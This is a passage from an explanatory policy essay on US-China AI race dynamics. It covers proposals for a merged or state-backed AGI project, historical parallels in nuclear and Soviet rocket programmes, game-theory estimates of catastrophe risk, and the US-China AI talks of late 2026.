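Belfield's partnership would reduce this danger by including allied governments and companies, which would pay part of the cost and expect some influence in return. The Netherlands, for example, has the main supplier of advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Allies could threaten to withhold these. But Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and doubts that East Asian allies could easily defy the country that defends them, so allied influence would be a fairly weak check.

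He also thinks full nationalisation is unlikely. Buying the companies at their market value would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without fair payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. Companies would cooperate more willingly if they could still profit from frontier AI.

In a podcast, Forethought discusses an "Intelsat model", which treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, in 1964. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 set up a rival, Intersputnik, with eight allied countries. A coalition for AI could similarly bring in America's friends and leave China to build its own.

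A narrower merger would restrict the single project to pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, and ban it from selling anything. Private companies would turn its models into products. This would limit the project's power, but the companies could still race to improve the models in later stages or through extra computation after training.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests ways to make a merger safer, without taking a position on whether merging is a good idea. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse new training runs. The project would have to stop at agreed danger thresholds, and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. The project would also keep the option of abandoning rapid development if researchers found no safe way to control the systems. Without such measures, a project with no domestic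 rival could still rush because its leaders wanted results.

### Control without ownership

A government can also gain control over private developers gradually, without buying them, through contracts, security requirements, export controls, or influence over who gets chips and electricity. This is known as soft nationalisation. The American government used some of these tools in 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's exports and approved the first customers for GPT-5.6.

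The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government project could use these powers to take so many chips that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run, though the companies would remain private. Whether the government could do this without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as mainly a power to make companies fill government orders first.

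Milder forms of soft nationalisation leave the race largely intact. Officials could decide who works on military systems or how companies protect their models, and the companies would still compete for customers. Developers might also compete to become the government's preferred supplier, which would give them another reason to build more capable models. To slow developers down, the government would have to use its control over contracts or chips to enforce a common pace.

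### When laboratories with the same owner compete

Public ownership does not necessarily end rivalry either. Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, opened after the physicist Edward Teller and others complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission funded both laboratories, and the University of California managed them.

Neither laboratory could earn a profit by beating the other, but they competed for warhead assignments, funding, nuclear tests and scientific reputation. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly, and the laboratory needed a success. In 1956 Teller promised the Navy a powerful warhead light enough for a new submarine missile, Polaris. The Navy accepted, and the first submarine armed with Polaris went on patrol in November 1960, well ahead of the original schedule.

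The warhead had serious faults. In 1966 officials thought three quarters of one version's stockpile was defective. Haste may have contributed, but a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 had also made it harder to test changes to the design.

It is less clear how much Livermore sped up the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale device on 1 November 1952, only two months after Livermore opened. The prospect of a second laboratory may have encouraged Los Alamos to hurry, but Livermore had hardly begun work.

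More recently, the two laboratories competed on reliability. Between 2005 and 2007 they designed rival replacements for an ageing warhead, and the government wanted one it could approve without a nuclear test. It chose Livermore's design, which was closer to a previously tested one, although Congress later stopped the project. Rival public AI laboratories could compete on safety in the same way if their government rewarded it, but a government worried about China might reward capability instead.

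The Soviet Union's rocket design bureaus also belonged to the state and competed fiercely. Sergei Korolev, Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel each led a bureau and wanted government orders, factories and support from powerful politicians. Chelomei employed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's son.

This competition could make work faster and more dangerous. In October 1960 Yangel's team was preparing the first launch of the R-16, a missile that could replace Korolev's R-7. Officials wanted to launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. Workers were still repairing the fuelled rocket on the launch pad when an engine fired by mistake, and the explosion killed dozens of people. The missile still entered service a year later. Military pressure was at least as important a cause of the rush as rivalry between the bureaus.

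In the race to the Moon, rivalry among its own designers seems to have slowed the Soviet Union down. In August 1964 the government assigned the landing to Korolev and a flight around the Moon to Chelomei, and the two planned to use different rockets and spacecraft. Korolev had also quarrelled over fuels with Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, who refused to build the engines he wanted, so Korolev turned to an aircraft-engine bureau with much less experience of rockets. His Moon rocket needed 30 engines in its first stage, and all four test launches failed between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet programme had also started years after the American one and had much less money.

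The Soviet bureaus split scarce money and expertise, so a government with two AI projects might get less progress from the same resources. Slowing progress this way would be a poor way to make AI safer, because each project could still cut tests to win the next order. A real merger would avoid that competition, but it would not stop competition with a rival abroad.

### How a foreign government might respond

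The Manhattan Project had no domestic competitor, but it helped set off a race with the Soviet Union. Stalin already had a small atomic programme, and he greatly expanded it after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, sooner than American intelligence had expected.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single American AI project could either ease or intensify the race with China. If the project extended the American lead, the United States might be under less pressure to race. But China might respond by accelerating its own work, which could cancel the advantage. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project, so merging American efforts would not necessarily extend the lead.

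In Gan's model, a merger of domestic developers can reduce the risk of catastrophe much less when a foreign rival remains. If three American developers race against an equally advanced Chinese one, the probability of catastrophe is 81 per cent. If the three merge but have no more computing power than one of them had alone, the probability falls to 53 per cent. Without the Chinese developer, the same merger would lower it from 75 to 6 per cent.

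The table below extends Gan's formulas to cases where the American project is ahead. Each country carries half of the danger, and the prize for winning is still three times what each country keeps regardless of who wins.

| American lead | American chance of the prize | American hurdle per month | Chinese hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 months | 61% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
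| 12 months | 71% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 24 months | 86% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

A longer lead makes the American project more willing to wait, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, but a six-month lead has only a small effect. It also makes China slightly more eager to hurry, because China expects a worse outcome if it loses and so gains proportionally more from catching up. The United States would need a lead of almost two years before its hurdle fell by half, and it might have to race to gain that lead.

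Belfield thinks an allied project would alarm China less than a purely American one. An American president could secretly order a surprise attack using advanced AI, but would find it harder to persuade several allies and companies to take part. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of this with China as reassurance. But China might see the partnership as a stronger hostile bloc, especially if the partners also denied it chips.

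Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons to avoid a race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a country about to lose the race might attack while it still could. The leading country might lose control of its AI because it had hurried. Even if it kept control, the people in charge could use the technology to undermine democracy at home.

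They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the original two-company game, each player does better by going fast whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each player prefers to go slowly if it is confident that the other will too. The two-company game becomes a trust dilemma if the risk from going fast rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

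| | China goes slowly | China goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **United States goes slowly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **United States goes fast** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Each country now does better by going slowly if it is more than two thirds sure that the other will do the same. If the risk is 80 per cent, each country needs to be only a quarter sure. Inspections could provide some of this confidence, and countries would need less of it if the evidence of danger were stronger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

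This argument depends on governments believing the risk is high. At a 20 per cent risk, going fast is still the better choice in the game, and leaders may think the risk is lower than that. In Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI).

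Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would readily start a war to stop the other's AI programme, since both have nuclear weapons and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. They also say China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could push China into racing.

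### How long the United States could slow down alone

Foreign competition limits how much any scheme can slow developers at home. A licence can guarantee an American developer's income or keep out other American companies, but it can't stop a Chinese developer from overtaking the American ones. A country may therefore be able to slow its own developers only while they are ahead of foreign rivals.

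In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that China was four to eight months behind the United States in capability. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered.

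Together, these estimates imply that without American progress to draw on, China would advance at between a third and two thirds of its usual pace. If the American frontier slowed, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. China might also adopt similar limits because it wants AI to be safe. If it didn't adopt them, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead.

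The group adds that racing may not protect the American lead. American companies can't yet keep out spies from a capable foreign state, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. If developers slowed capability research while quickly improving security, the United States could have a larger lead when AI became superhuman.

In the group's illustrative example, domestic rules lower the risk of an AI takeover from 75 to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead. Gan finds a similar risk, 47 per cent, for a common rule with at most a year's delay. But Gan took the 75 per cent from the same example, so the two results are not independent.

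The year is also a rough estimate, and the group doesn't show in detail how it arrived at that figure. China could catch up sooner if its companies put more effort into original research once they had less to copy. It might also fall behind by less than expected in a partial slowdown, because American companies would still be producing models for it to distil.

The opposing view is that the United States should use its lead to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American developers must keep their technological advantage because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China gained the lead, American safety rules would not influence the most powerful systems. A government might also be reluctant to lift a slowdown in time because it would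 be unsure how close China was.

These are good reasons to be cautious about a long national pause, but they are weaker against a short one that the government could reverse. Bessent himself says that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own advanced chip industry. If so, the United States may have more time than the current gap between models suggests. But he was defending his government's export controls, so he had a reason to stress their success.

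Merging developers into a single state-backed project could ease or intensify the race with China. The project could protect its research better, leaving China less to steal, and could stop quickly if the government ordered it to. But it would also be a more obvious national challenge to China than several private companies, and a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it might find it harder to stop.

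The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement with China could last for years or even decades, while the United States could probably gain only about a year of extra time by acting alone. The agreement would need stronger checks than a domestic rule, because a government can hide data centres and tamper with monitoring equipment more easily than a company can. It would also have to deal with the chips that developers were not using for research. If the agreement collapsed after several years, both countries could use those chips at once and advance very quickly.

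### Talks between the United States and China

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but had announced no limit on the speed of development. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a September meeting in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. One analyst asked what would count as an incident and who would respond on each side.

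On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing models. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China said afterwards that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement could reduce the danger of a machine starting a war, but Bessent said it would not affect the two countries' competition in AI.

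That competition had intensified three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. They may lengthen the American lead, but they also give China more reason to build its own chips and less reason to trust an American promise to slow down.

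Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.
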